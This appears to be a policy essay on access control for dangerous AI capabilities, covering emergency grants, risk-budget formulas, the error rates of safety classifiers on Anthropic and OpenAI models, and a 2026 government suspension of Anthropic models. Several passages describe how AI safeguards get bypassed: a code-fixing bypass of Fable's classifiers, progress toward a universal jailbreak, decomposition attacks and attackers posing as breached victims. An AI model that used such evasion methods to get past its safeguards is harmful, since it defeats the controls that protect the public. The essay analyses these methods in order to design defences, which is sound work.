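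Staff rarely used the override, but they used it as intended in only 8.2% of instances, according to the audit finding quoted in PortSwigger's *Audit finds centralized database puts patient privacy at risk*. Two full-time reviewers could have examined all 205 overrides in March, even at an hour per case. Yet ANAO found that the agency running the system had no adequate way to make sure that each use respected patients' privacy. Neither the agency nor the healthcare providers had reported any of the doubtful cases to the privacy regulator.

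Five years later the regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), surveyed 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies that, according to the agency's log, had used the override in 2022. In OAIC's *Handling of personal information* (2024), 145 of the 222 that answered a question about using the override said they had not used it at all. Fewer than 13% of respondents reviewed their access logs. Of the 89 with a written policy on recording each override, almost half did not keep those records. Sixty-five respondents gave the patient's consent as a reason for using the override, although the law allows it only for serious threats.

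The threat of punishment had not prevented this. OAIC's *My Health Record emergency access function* states that unauthorised use carries civil and criminal penalties, but a penalty deters few people if their own employer doesn't know about the override. The regulator could discover the gap only because the system's operator kept a separate log that did not depend on the clinics' memory or honesty.

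### Risk as something to spend

The classified-information system, by contrast, denied access to anyone who lacked either a high enough clearance or a recognised need to know. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reported to the Defense Department that this rigidity was leading people to work around the system. According to The Washington Times (2004), JASON found the clearance process "glacially slow", and troops were leaving pictures from Predator drones unclassified and protecting them with improvised rules. The overly strict rules had reduced protection because people avoided them, much as Norwegian clinicians had come to use the override routinely.

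JASON proposed quantifying risk and setting an acceptable level for it. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the government would first decide how many secret documents it could accept losing in a year. The number has to be above zero, because every operation carries some risk. The government would then share information more widely until it reached that level. The risk would depend on the transaction as well as the document. For example, showing a cleared officer a page on a secure screen is safer than giving him a paper copy.

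J. William Leonard, who then oversaw the secrecy system, broadly agreed with the criticism. He also pointed out that the rules allow agencies to classify information but don't require them to, so agencies had chosen some of the rigidity themselves. Secrecy News noted that the proposal also ignored the bureaucratic interests that secrecy serves.

Robert McGraw of the National Security Agency (NSA) developed a related idea called risk-adaptable access control and presented it in 2009 at a workshop that NIST co-hosted. Under the older rules, need mattered only because people who lacked it were denied access. *Risk Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* (McGraw, 2009) also lets a strong need justify access that would otherwise be denied. The organisation sets a normal limit on risk and a higher, absolute limit. When the risk falls between the two, the system grants access only if the need is critical.

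*Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, an unsigned concept paper, describes how such a system decides whether to grant access. The system estimates the risk from the person, the equipment, the location and the information, and compares it with the limit. If the risk is acceptable, the system checks the person's need for access where the policy requires it. If the risk is too high, the system checks whether the policy lets need outweigh this kind of risk and, if so, whether the need is great enough, perhaps by asking a supervisor. Soldiers under fire, for example, might receive a document that they could not open in barracks. The system then records the reasons for its decision so that administrators can adjust the policy later.

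According to the concept paper, a cyberattack could lead to either tighter or looser rules. A hospital under attack has reason to loosen them for its investigators, who need more help, and to tighten them for its existing accounts, which are less trustworthy.

### A worked example

Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, turned the general idea into arithmetic. Their basic formula is:

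risk = value of the information × probability of unauthorised disclosure

The system allows a request if its risk is below a "soft boundary" and refuses it if the risk is above a "hard boundary". In between, it allows the request with safeguards, such as closer auditing or a sealed-off computing environment, and deducts the risk above the soft boundary from the user's risk budget.

To estimate the probability, Cheng and colleagues start with how tempting a document would be to a given reader. Let s be the reader's clearance and o the document's sensitivity, both on a scale from 1 to 10. With the settings in their published example, the temptation T and the probability P are:

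T = 10^(o − s) / (11 − o)

P = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − T))

T grows tenfold for each level the reader's clearance drops. The full model adds the chance of an accidental leak, which counts for more when the reader has little need for the information. The example below ignores that chance because it assumes the reader's need is strong.

In this example, a document has sensitivity 7 and its disclosure would cause a loss of 100 units. The soft boundary is 10 units and the hard boundary is 50.

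| Reader's clearance | Temptation | Probability | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.25 | 6% | 6 units | Allow |
| 6 | 2.5 | 38% | 38 units | Allow with safeguards and charge 28 units |
| 5 | 25 | Almost 100% | Almost 100 units | Refuse |

The older rule would refuse the reader with clearance 6 outright. Here she can open the document, but only twice on a budget of 60 units. The budget gives her a reason to save exceptions for work that matters, whereas a hospital override requires only a few words of explanation from the clinician. The budget also limits what a thief could do with her account, and the organisation can cap its total estimated risk by limiting the sum of all budgets.

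The weakness is in the probabilities. If an administrator changes the 3 in the second formula to a 2, the estimated chance that the reader with clearance 6 will leak the document rises from 38% to 62%, and the system refuses her access even though nothing about her or the document has changed. The formula also assigns a probability of at least about 4.7%, even to the most trusted reader of the least sensitive document. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities are guesses, and reply that every access policy rests on guesses, most of them hidden. That is a good reason to write the numbers down, but it doesn't make a budget of 60 units a reliable limit on real damage.

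The system was more predictable for its users than its formulas suggest. Users could set the maximum risk they would accept for a question. The software then offered them several ways of answering it and showed the risk of each, so they knew the risk before choosing, even if they could not have calculated it.

Cheng and colleagues built the model into System S, an IBM research prototype for analysing large flows of data, and illustrated it with a fictional future brokerage. They report no results from daily use, so the experiment does not show whether budgets made users careful or only led them to look for ways around the system. The RAdAC concept paper projected full implementation for "2016 and beyond". In 2009, McGraw listed unsolved problems that included measuring need, measuring trust in people without clearances, calculating risk in real time and revoking access to information.

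### An emergency grant for an AI model

An AI company could combine the two approaches in an emergency grant, a temporary approval that gives the victim of an attack access to a restricted capability. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has examined how to give independent evaluators secure access to frontier models, but evaluators can wait for an ordinary review. Proposals from health care and corporate security are more useful for emergencies.

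*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a medical override that verifies who the clinician and patient are, infers the type of emergency from the patient's physical measurements, and opens only the part of the record needed for that emergency. The override therefore doesn't rely on the clinician's word. For company data, *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) recommends emergency accounts that have no permissions of their own and can only request temporary ones. Each request requires approval from several people and immediately alerts the security team. Permanently powerful emergency accounts are themselves targets, and the proposal cites a breach at Microsoft in which the attacker used one.

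For the hospital that wants to validate an exploit, such a grant could work as follows. Before any incident, the hospital registers its systems and the names and telephone numbers of three people who may declare an emergency. When an intrusion occurs, two of the three must declare an emergency. The AI company then asks an outside body, such as the national cybersecurity agency or an incident-response firm it has already vetted, to confirm the incident, and calls one of the registered numbers itself.

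The formula from Cheng and colleagues can help an AI company decide how much proof to demand. Suppose that in one year 1,000 real victims and 100 impostors ask for emergency grants for exploit work, and that each misused grant does 1,000 units of damage. If a written claim is enough, 9.1% of the grants go to impostors, and the average risk per grant is 91 units. Now suppose the company requires outside confirmation, which stops 98 of the impostors but also wrongly blocks 50 of the real victims, hospitals and companies in the middle of an attack. Impostors then hold 2 of 952 grants, and the average risk falls to about 2 units.

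Narrowing the task reduces the damage that misuse could do. If a grant covers only the analysis of logs and malicious files, misuse might do 10 units of damage. The average risk is then 0.9 units even without outside confirmation, which is less than that of a confirmed grant for exploit work. The numbers are invented, but the comparison holds whenever the narrower task is much less dangerous. This supports opening the grant in two stages. A registered team could start analysing its logs within minutes of declaring an emergency, help that Hugging Face's responders lacked. The team could validate an exploit only after confirmation, and only on a test copy of a system that the hospital had registered. The grant would never cover attacks on anyone's live systems.

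The grant should end at a fixed time, for example 24 hours after it opens, unless the outside body confirms that the emergency continues. If it lasted until someone declared the incident over, it could stay open for months, because closing a case is rarely urgent. A risk budget could limit exploit requests within each period. A long attack might exhaust that budget while the hospital still needed access, so the outside body should also be able to increase it.

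The Australian survey is a good reason for the AI company to do the review rather than leave it to the hospital. The company already logs every request, and someone there who did not approve the grant should read the log within a few days. If a review takes four hours, two full-time reviewers can handle about 20 grants a week. If the number stays above that, the company should hire more reviewers or find out why so many members need emergency access. If most of the grants are for the same routine task, the company should move that task into an ordinary access tier, as the Norwegian studies recommend for hospital records.

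### An attacker who poses as the victim

A criminal who invents a hospital, or falsely claims to work for a real one, would probably fail this procedure because he isn't registered and the outside body would have no incident to confirm.

A criminal who has broken into the hospital's systems is much more dangerous, because he has caused a real emergency. He can send the declaration from the security chief's own email account, attach genuine alerts and wait for the national agency to confirm, correctly, that the hospital is under attack. This evidence proves that there is an incident, but not who is making the request. The framework for medical records has an easier task, because a patient's pulse and blood pressure accurately show who needs treatment, whereas an intruder can produce as many security alerts as he likes.

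The telephone call is therefore essential, and so is a delay on changes to the registered numbers. If a new number takes a week to become valid, an intruder can't substitute their own during an attack. The precaution of using only a new account on a clean machine applies here too. Requiring two people to declare the emergency gives some protection against a dishonest employee, but not against two working together.

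If an attacker gets through anyway, the damage depends on the stage he reaches. He might learn from log analysis which of his traces the defenders can see, which would help him but fall far short of giving him a new weapon. He would learn from exploit validation whether his next attack will work, even if the AI company runs the test on its own machines and returns only a yes or no. No restriction on the output can solve this, because the hospital needs the same answer he does.

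If declaring an emergency automatically froze a hospital's existing accounts, a criminal could lock out the security team with a false declaration. The freeze should therefore also wait for the telephone call, even though an intruder using a stolen account would keep access for a few minutes longer.

Reviewing access afterwards will deter a criminal who misuses an AI model less than it deters a clinician. A hospital can find and dismiss a doctor, but an AI company may never learn the criminal's real name and can't recall exploit code he has already copied. AI companies can be stricter than hospitals before they grant access, at least where a blocked team can use an open-weight model instead, because a doctor who can't open a patient's record has no substitute for it.

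The strict rules most affect organisations that never registered. A small clinic that first hears of the scheme during an attack would have no trusted telephone number on file, and the AI company could not safely accept one then. An approved incident-response firm could do the work for the clinic if the AI company had already cleared the firm to serve clients.

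## Classifiers that decide request by request

On the most capable public models, a safety classifier screens every request, including those from a clinic that never registered with the AI company. The system then answers the request, blocks it or *reroutes* it to a less capable model. Users don't have to apply or wait for a reviewer, so time to grant is close to zero. But the classifier usually has little information about the sender, and it flags some legitimate requests and misses some harmful ones.

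### Fable 5's launch safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only Glasswing's partners received, and differs mainly in its classifiers. According to Anthropic, when the classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answered in Fable's place and the user saw a notice. The classifiers also screened for distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. An attacker therefore gains less from its answers, and an honest user still gets some help.

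The check has two stages, as SC Media reported from the model's technical documentation. The first is a quick check that screens everything for signs of misuse in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A more careful classifier then makes the final decision, but runs only on what the first stage flagged.

Anthropic set Fable 5's classifier to block some requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin", and it was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The company blocked almost all biology requests at first, because refining the classifier before release would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

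In July Anthropic published a list of the cyber work it meant to block, with categories for prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign work. Low-risk work includes scanning publicly accessible systems. Many of these requests should pass, but the margin still catches "a large fraction" of them. Benign work includes debugging, log analysis and incident response, and any block there is likely to be a mistake. At launch, Rob T. Lee of SANS had told CSO that Fable 5 automatically rerouted his routine incident response, detection and basic forensic work, much of which was benign by the July list.

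Anthropic's main published figure is that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This counts correct and mistaken triggers together, so it isn't a false-block rate. It also counts sessions, not requests. If a typical session had 20 requests and each affected session had one flag, 5% of sessions would be 0.25% of requests. But a security team that discusses exploits all day might trigger the safeguards in nearly every session.

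The evidence on false passes is encouraging but limited. In tests where nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they stopped Fable from making any progress on hacking tasks. An outside partner found that Fable complied with none of its harmful single requests, even when the partner disguised them with publicly known techniques. But in a short test, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a wide range of forbidden requests through. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such methods out, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale.

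### Monitoring in GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had introduced a similar system four months earlier with GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a fast first classifier that only decides whether text concerns cybersecurity, with a threshold set to catch at least 90% of such text. A second model then reasons about the flagged text and sorts it into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use or harmful actions.

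OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the system rerouted high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2. The company expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. At first, only an alpha version of Codex's command-line program showed a notice of rerouting, though OpenAI promised notices in its other programs within days.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI published accuracy figures for the second stage:

| Text the monitor read | Dangerous content it caught | Flags that were correct |
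|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

On this test the monitor missed about 22% of the dangerous prompts and 11% of the dangerous answers, and most of its flags were mistaken. OpenAI had deliberately made the test hard by using borderline cases and earlier successful evasions, so these rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. The company accepted the mistaken flags in order to catch more dangerous content. Outside testers then spent 2,151 hours looking for content that the monitor should have blocked but didn't, and experts confirmed 132 cases, or about one for every 16 hours.

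In addition to the monitor, OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and it recorded strikes against accounts. Logged-in users had access to the advanced capabilities by default, but those who often used the high-risk ones had to verify their identity to keep that access. With these measures, the company didn't have to reach a final judgment about a user from a single request.

False alarms inconvenience users and also weaken security. OpenAI warns of a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem, in which reviewers have to check so many false alarms that they find real attackers more slowly.

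### Why most blocks can be mistaken

Most of the requests a classifier blocks can come from legitimate users, just as most of the sessions cut off automatically as suspected stolen can belong to legitimate users. Suppose an AI company receives one million cybersecurity requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious. If its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it flags 950 malicious requests and 19,980 legitimate ones.

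| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 979,020 |

If the company blocks every flagged request, it stops 950 harmful requests and 19,980 legitimate ones, so only about 4.5% of its blocks are correct. Legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones by 999 to one, so even though the classifier flags only 2% of them, they make up most of the flagged requests.

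Catching more attackers would barely raise the share of blocks that are correct. Even with a perfect catch rate, it would be only 4.8%. Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to about 32%. A company that wants its blocks to be fair should therefore concentrate on not flagging harmless requests that look harmful.

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's figures of 24% and 37% can't replace them. Malicious requests are probably much rarer in live traffic than in a test set built around dangerous content, so a smaller share of the flags would be correct. But most legitimate requests in live traffic are easier to recognise than borderline test cases, which would raise that share.

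### When a flag justifies a refusal

Whether 4.5% is acceptable depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let B be the benefit lost when the system refuses a legitimate user, H the harm done when it helps a malicious one, and p the probability that a flagged request is malicious. On average, refusing costs (1 − p)B and helping costs pH. Refusing is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which means:

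p / (1 − p) > B / H

The left side is the odds that a flagged request is malicious. It equals the odds before the flag multiplied by the ratio of the two flagging rates. In the example, the classifier flags 95% of malicious requests and 2% of legitimate ones, so the ratio is 47.5.

The odds that a stranger is an attacker are 1 to 999 before the flag and about 0.048 after it. Suppose the company believes the odds for a group of verified users are 1 to 99,999. The same flag raises those odds to only about 0.0005. If B/H is 0.01, so that helping one attacker does as much harm as refusing 100 legitimate users, the company should refuse the stranger and serve the verified user, even if their requests are identical.

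Changing B/H produces quite different policies. The second row of the table gives the odds of malice for each kind of user, and the rows below it give the better decision.

| B/H | Stranger, no flag | Stranger, flagged | Verified, no flag | Verified, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Odds of malice* | *0.00005* | *0.048* | *0.0000005* | *0.0005* |
| 0.1 | Serve | Serve | Serve | Serve |
| 0.01 | Serve | Refuse | Serve | Serve |
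| 0.0001 | Serve | Refuse | Serve | Refuse |
| 0.00001 | Refuse | Refuse | Serve | Refuse |

When the possible harm is small, the company should ignore the flag. When it is very large, the company should refuse flagged requests even from approved users, as Anthropic does for ransomware and mass destruction of data. In the last row, the harm is so great that the company should refuse unapproved users even when their requests aren't flagged. This amounts to an allow list, similar to the policy Anthropic chose for Mythos Preview in April.

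A legitimate user loses less when a request is rerouted to a weaker model than when it is refused. Suppose the weaker model gives an honest user 80% of the benefit and an attacker 10% of the harm. Rerouting then loses 0.2B of benefit and prevents 0.9H of harm, so with B/H at 0.01 the threshold falls from 0.01 to about 0.002. The company can therefore reasonably reroute requests that it shouldn't refuse outright, which partly justifies Fable's wide margin. This justification is weaker for the hospital team that wants to validate an exploit, because the weaker model may be unable to do the job or may block it too.

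The rule is only as good as its estimates. Nobody can measure H well, and the verified user's advantage depends entirely on the low odds before the flag. During an intrusion, the chance that an attacker controls one of the hospital's accounts might rise a hundredfold. The odds for that account would then roughly match a stranger's, and the rule would refuse its flagged requests.

OpenAI's measurements show how much verification can change the answer to the same kind of request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of tasks that each model completed with and without Daybreak Blue:

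| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a demonstration exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Imitating an attacker in a security test | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Blue made almost no difference in the August test of more extreme requests, but it makes a very large difference for tasks like the hospital's. Members with only Blue approval still didn't get this benefit on Astra in late November.

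### How the newer models behave

Anthropic narrowed Fable's biology safeguards first, with an August update that cut biology-related fallbacks (switches to a weaker model) by about 85% in the company's testing (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). It rewrote the classifier's rules for what to allow, asked experts to comment on them, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't, so the model remains unsuitable for professional drug development. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but it gave no figures for how much harmful content the classifier missed before and after the update.

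Fable 5.1 followed in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Customers had been complaining about the interventions. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to different models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of them. Anthropic still kept the classifiers cautious because the new model was better at hacking, and said they were more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

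Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists the current rules, which also cover Fable 5.2. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, and flagged cyber requests go to Opus 4.8. Some requests to build frontier AI models also go to Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no answer from any model. Fable can help with routine security tasks, but Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates.

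Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks before the model starts to answer if they concern biology, distillation or AI development, because its false-positive rates are lowest there. It doesn't charge for such blocks in cybersecurity, which suggests that false positives are more common in that field.

After a switch, the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user changes it back. The flagged text remains in the conversation, so it can trigger the classifier again after the user changes back. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

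Astra's monitors keep the two-stage design of GPT-5.3-Codex and add a check on the model's internal activations for higher-risk uses. If the activations suggest a harmful answer is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check evaluates the content. The system then either blocks the answer or resumes sending it. A false alarm at the first stage therefore pauses the answer instead of blocking it.

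The stricter safeguards blocked more legitimate requests in at least one outside test. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, sent both OpenAI models requests it had sorted into harmful and benign.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests let through | 33.8% | 17.1% |
| Benign requests refused | 1.0% | 4.7% |

Astra let through roughly half as many harmful requests as Sol but refused almost five times as many benign ones. Sol refused harmful requests at about 66 times the rate of benign ones, and Astra at about 18 times, so a refusal from Astra is weaker evidence that the user meant harm. These results describe the whole system, because the test counts the models' own refusals as well as the classifiers'. It also counts evasive answers as refusals.

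### Thresholds that users can't see

Neither company publishes its threshold for blocking a request. Anthropic classes scanning public systems as low-risk, but a user can't tell from this whether a particular scan will fall inside the safety margin. Anthropic also allows Fable to look for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could find, but not for those that only a model of its class could find. A team can't know which kind its code contains before submitting it, and the boundary between the two kinds should shift each time a competitor releases a better model.

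A notice at least lets users know that a safeguard has acted. In June Anthropic used one safeguard that affected machine-learning work without notifying users. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* quotes the company's explanation that hidden safeguards can be narrower and make very few mistakes, and its later admission that this was "the wrong tradeoff". Visible safeguards are easier to get around, so Anthropic expected to block more legitimate work after making the safeguard visible. The change still seems worthwhile, because a notice lets researchers use another tool when they might otherwise rely on a worse answer without knowing it.

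Programs need the notice in a form they can read. Anthropic's API doesn't switch models automatically. Until the customer configures switching, a blocked request returns the ordinary success code and gives the reason for stopping in a separate field. If the hospital's nightly check reads only the code, it may record a blocked request as a finished job, which is the silent failure that Campbell and colleagues warned about.

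### Harmful work in harmless pieces

Decomposition attacks are especially hard to catch with a classifier that reads one request at a time. In February OpenAI listed them as an under-studied risk, and its Astra documentation considers work that a user spreads across sessions, accounts, products and tools. If each piece looks the same as a legitimate request, the classifier flags both equally often. The ratio in the decision rule is then 1, so a flag does not change the odds of malice.

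The remedy is to look at a longer history, as OpenAI does for accounts it considers higher risk. But adding up flags can mislead, because they are rarely independent. Two independent flags would raise the odds that a stranger is malicious from 1:999 to about 2.3:1, making malice more likely than not. But a hospital team decoding an intruder's commands will trigger the same classifier all night for the same innocent reason, so fifty flags are hardly more evidence of malice than one.

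The consequences can extend beyond the flagged requests. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily revoke an API customer's access to a model when suspicious activity passes certain unpublished thresholds. If the customer labels each of its users with a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise the whole organisation may lose access. A software company that serves 200 hospitals without such labels could therefore lose the model for all of them because of suspicious activity at one. The page mentions a seven-day period and tells customers who need access sooner to contact support, but gives no deadline for a reply.

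### Changing behaviour and retained data

Fable had four versions of its safeguards in about four months. The model launched in June, was withdrawn by government order, and returned in July with a revised classifier that flagged more routine coding. An August update loosened the restrictions on biology, and in September Fable 5.1 intervened in fewer cyber requests. Most of these changes helped legitimate users, but a hospital that had tested its incident procedures in June couldn't assume that the results still held in July. It could rerun the same set of typical requests after every update.

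Developers also need records to improve the classifiers and to notice attacks that span many requests. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it introduced a 30-day retention rule for all traffic on models of that class, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train new models on this data and to log every time a person looks at it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that customers depend on these safeguards but don't operate them. For example, a hospital may have to let an outside company keep sensitive text for a month to support a filter whose settings the hospital can't change.

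OpenAI lets some API customers opt out of data retention, but applies extra blocks to their individual requests. This makes sense because a company that keeps no history has less evidence that an odd request is part of months of legitimate work. Customers with the strictest duties of confidentiality may therefore face more interruptions, and an error can occur when the model has already sent half of its answer.

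## The US government's restrictions on new models in 2026

In June 2026 an order from the US government caused every user of Anthropic's two newest models to lose access within hours, regardless of their approval, past conduct or choice of words. Over the following weeks the government allowed specific named organisations to regain access, and it later approved lists of customers for models not yet available to the public.

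### From a voluntary order to a directive

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It requires agencies to set up a classified test of models' hacking skills, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not require a licence to release a model. The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

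Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary.

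A letter from the Commerce Department reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the government's records, alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

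The Commerce Department used export-control law, which usually governs sales of goods and technology abroad. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks it probably sent an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without a draft rule or public comment. The government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. This procedure lets the government revoke access very quickly, with no published notice to warn customers beforehand.

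Access came back in stages:

| Users | Model | Access returned | Time without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved US organisations | Mythos 5 | 26 June | About 14 days |
| General public | Fable 5 | 1 July | About 19 days |
| Other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones | Mythos 5 | After 30 June | At least 18 days |

### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

The directive allowed US citizens to use both models. But software can apply a rule only to facts it has on record, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. If Anthropic didn't know a user's nationality, it could allow access and risk breaking the order, refuse access, or verify the user's nationality. Verification would have taken far longer than 90 minutes, so Anthropic refused access to everyone.

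Location would have been a poor substitute for nationality. A French engineer living in Boston connects from an American address and may pay with an American card, but the order still covered her. If one million accounts had American billing addresses and one holder in twenty was a foreign national, Anthropic would have given 50,000 people access that the order forbade by leaving those accounts active.

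Even checking every account holder's passport wouldn't have been enough, because many people reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, warns that the duty could extend to API calls, internal tools and agents that pass requests along. When a hospital's software sends a question to Fable, Anthropic sees the hospital's account but not the nurse who typed the question. The hospital would have to check its own staff and block access for those who are foreign nationals. The forum group that reached Mythos Preview through a supplier had exploited a similar gap between the account and the person using it.

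Anthropic could have applied the order narrowly if it had recorded every user's nationality from the start, but it would have had to collect and guard identity papers from an enormous number of people in case a government one day asked. An easier remedy is for the government to base its orders on facts that companies already hold. The partial restoration on 26 June worked roughly this way, because the government approved named US organisations. This may also explain why Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards, since Anthropic had only ever given Mythos 5 to a short list of organisations that the government could approve.

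A ban based on nationality can also apply to the developer's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the model.

### What defenders lost

CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that a measure meant to stop cyberattacks hurt defenders. This is plausible, but nobody has published a count of the patches the shutdown delayed or the intrusions it allowed. The loss also varied considerably between users.

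Security teams on the public model lost less than the headlines suggested, because Fable's classifiers already passed flagged security requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. They lost Fable's help with the work that the classifiers let through, such as repairing ordinary code. The Amazon bypass seems to have involved much the same work. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026) cites the security researcher Katie Moussouris, who confirmed that the bypass consisted of asking the model to fix code. The testers had used open-source programs with known flaws and new programs with planted flaws.

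Glasswing's partners lost access to Mythos 5, a stronger tool than Fable because it would do work that Fable refused. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, so the partners could probably go back to Mythos Preview. That would have reduced the disruption, but not for a team that had already rebuilt its scanning around Mythos 5.

Automated systems were more exposed to the restrictions than people typing questions. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that called the two models and check where its requests would go instead. For example, a hospital's nightly security check that relied on Fable 5 and had no fallback model would have failed on a Friday evening, when the person who could fix it was probably at home.

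The directive also had commercial consequences. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the directive. According to Rasser, the company told the court that losing access was making its business less viable.

### The dispute over the evidence

David Sacks has made most of the government's case in public. In Rozenshtein's summary of that case, a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the bypass, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused, so the government reluctantly issued the directive as a last resort. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

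There were grounds for concern. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using capabilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and someone had bypassed part of the safeguards within three days of launch. The UK's AI Security Institute had also made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic replied that this bypass was narrow. On 12 June it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, known flaws. By 30 June Anthropic had a fuller account, in which the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. This may be what Sacks meant by a weapon. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration exploit,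 including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

If these results are right, attackers could get elsewhere anything they lost in the shutdown. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but at least one outside expert agreed. Alex Stamos of Stanford University, formerly Facebook's security chief, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action. This was his impression of his colleagues' views, not a survey, but the article also mentions a broad group of experts who criticised the government.

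The public evidence on the reported technique favours Anthropic. Officials have never published their reasons, so this evidence can't rule out that they knew something else.

Some critics suspected that the government issued the directive because of a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, after it sought limits on how the military used its models, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar export controls on comparable models. But two weeks after the directive, the government also asked OpenAI to limit a release, which is hard to explain as hostility to Anthropic.

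### Acting before a risk is understood

A government can be right to act even when its evidence later turns out to be weak. It can lift a suspension, but nobody can recall an exploit that an attacker has already copied. Let q be the chance that a bypass is serious, D the damage it would then do for each day it stays open, and C the daily cost of a shutdown. Suspending the model is the better choice when:

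qD > C

Suppose D is 100 units and C is 2. A 5% chance of a serious bypass then justifies a suspension, because the expected damage is 5 units a day, which is more than C. If three days of testing reduce the chance to 1%, the expected damage falls to 1 unit a day, which is less than C, and the government should lift the suspension. The argument for acting early is therefore also an argument for testing quickly, and it supports the first weekend of the June shutdown much better than the third week.

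D should count only the damage that attackers couldn't do with other models, so running the same tasks on competing models is one of the most useful tests. It is also quick. Anthropic said on the day of the directive that GPT-5.5 could match what Fable had done.

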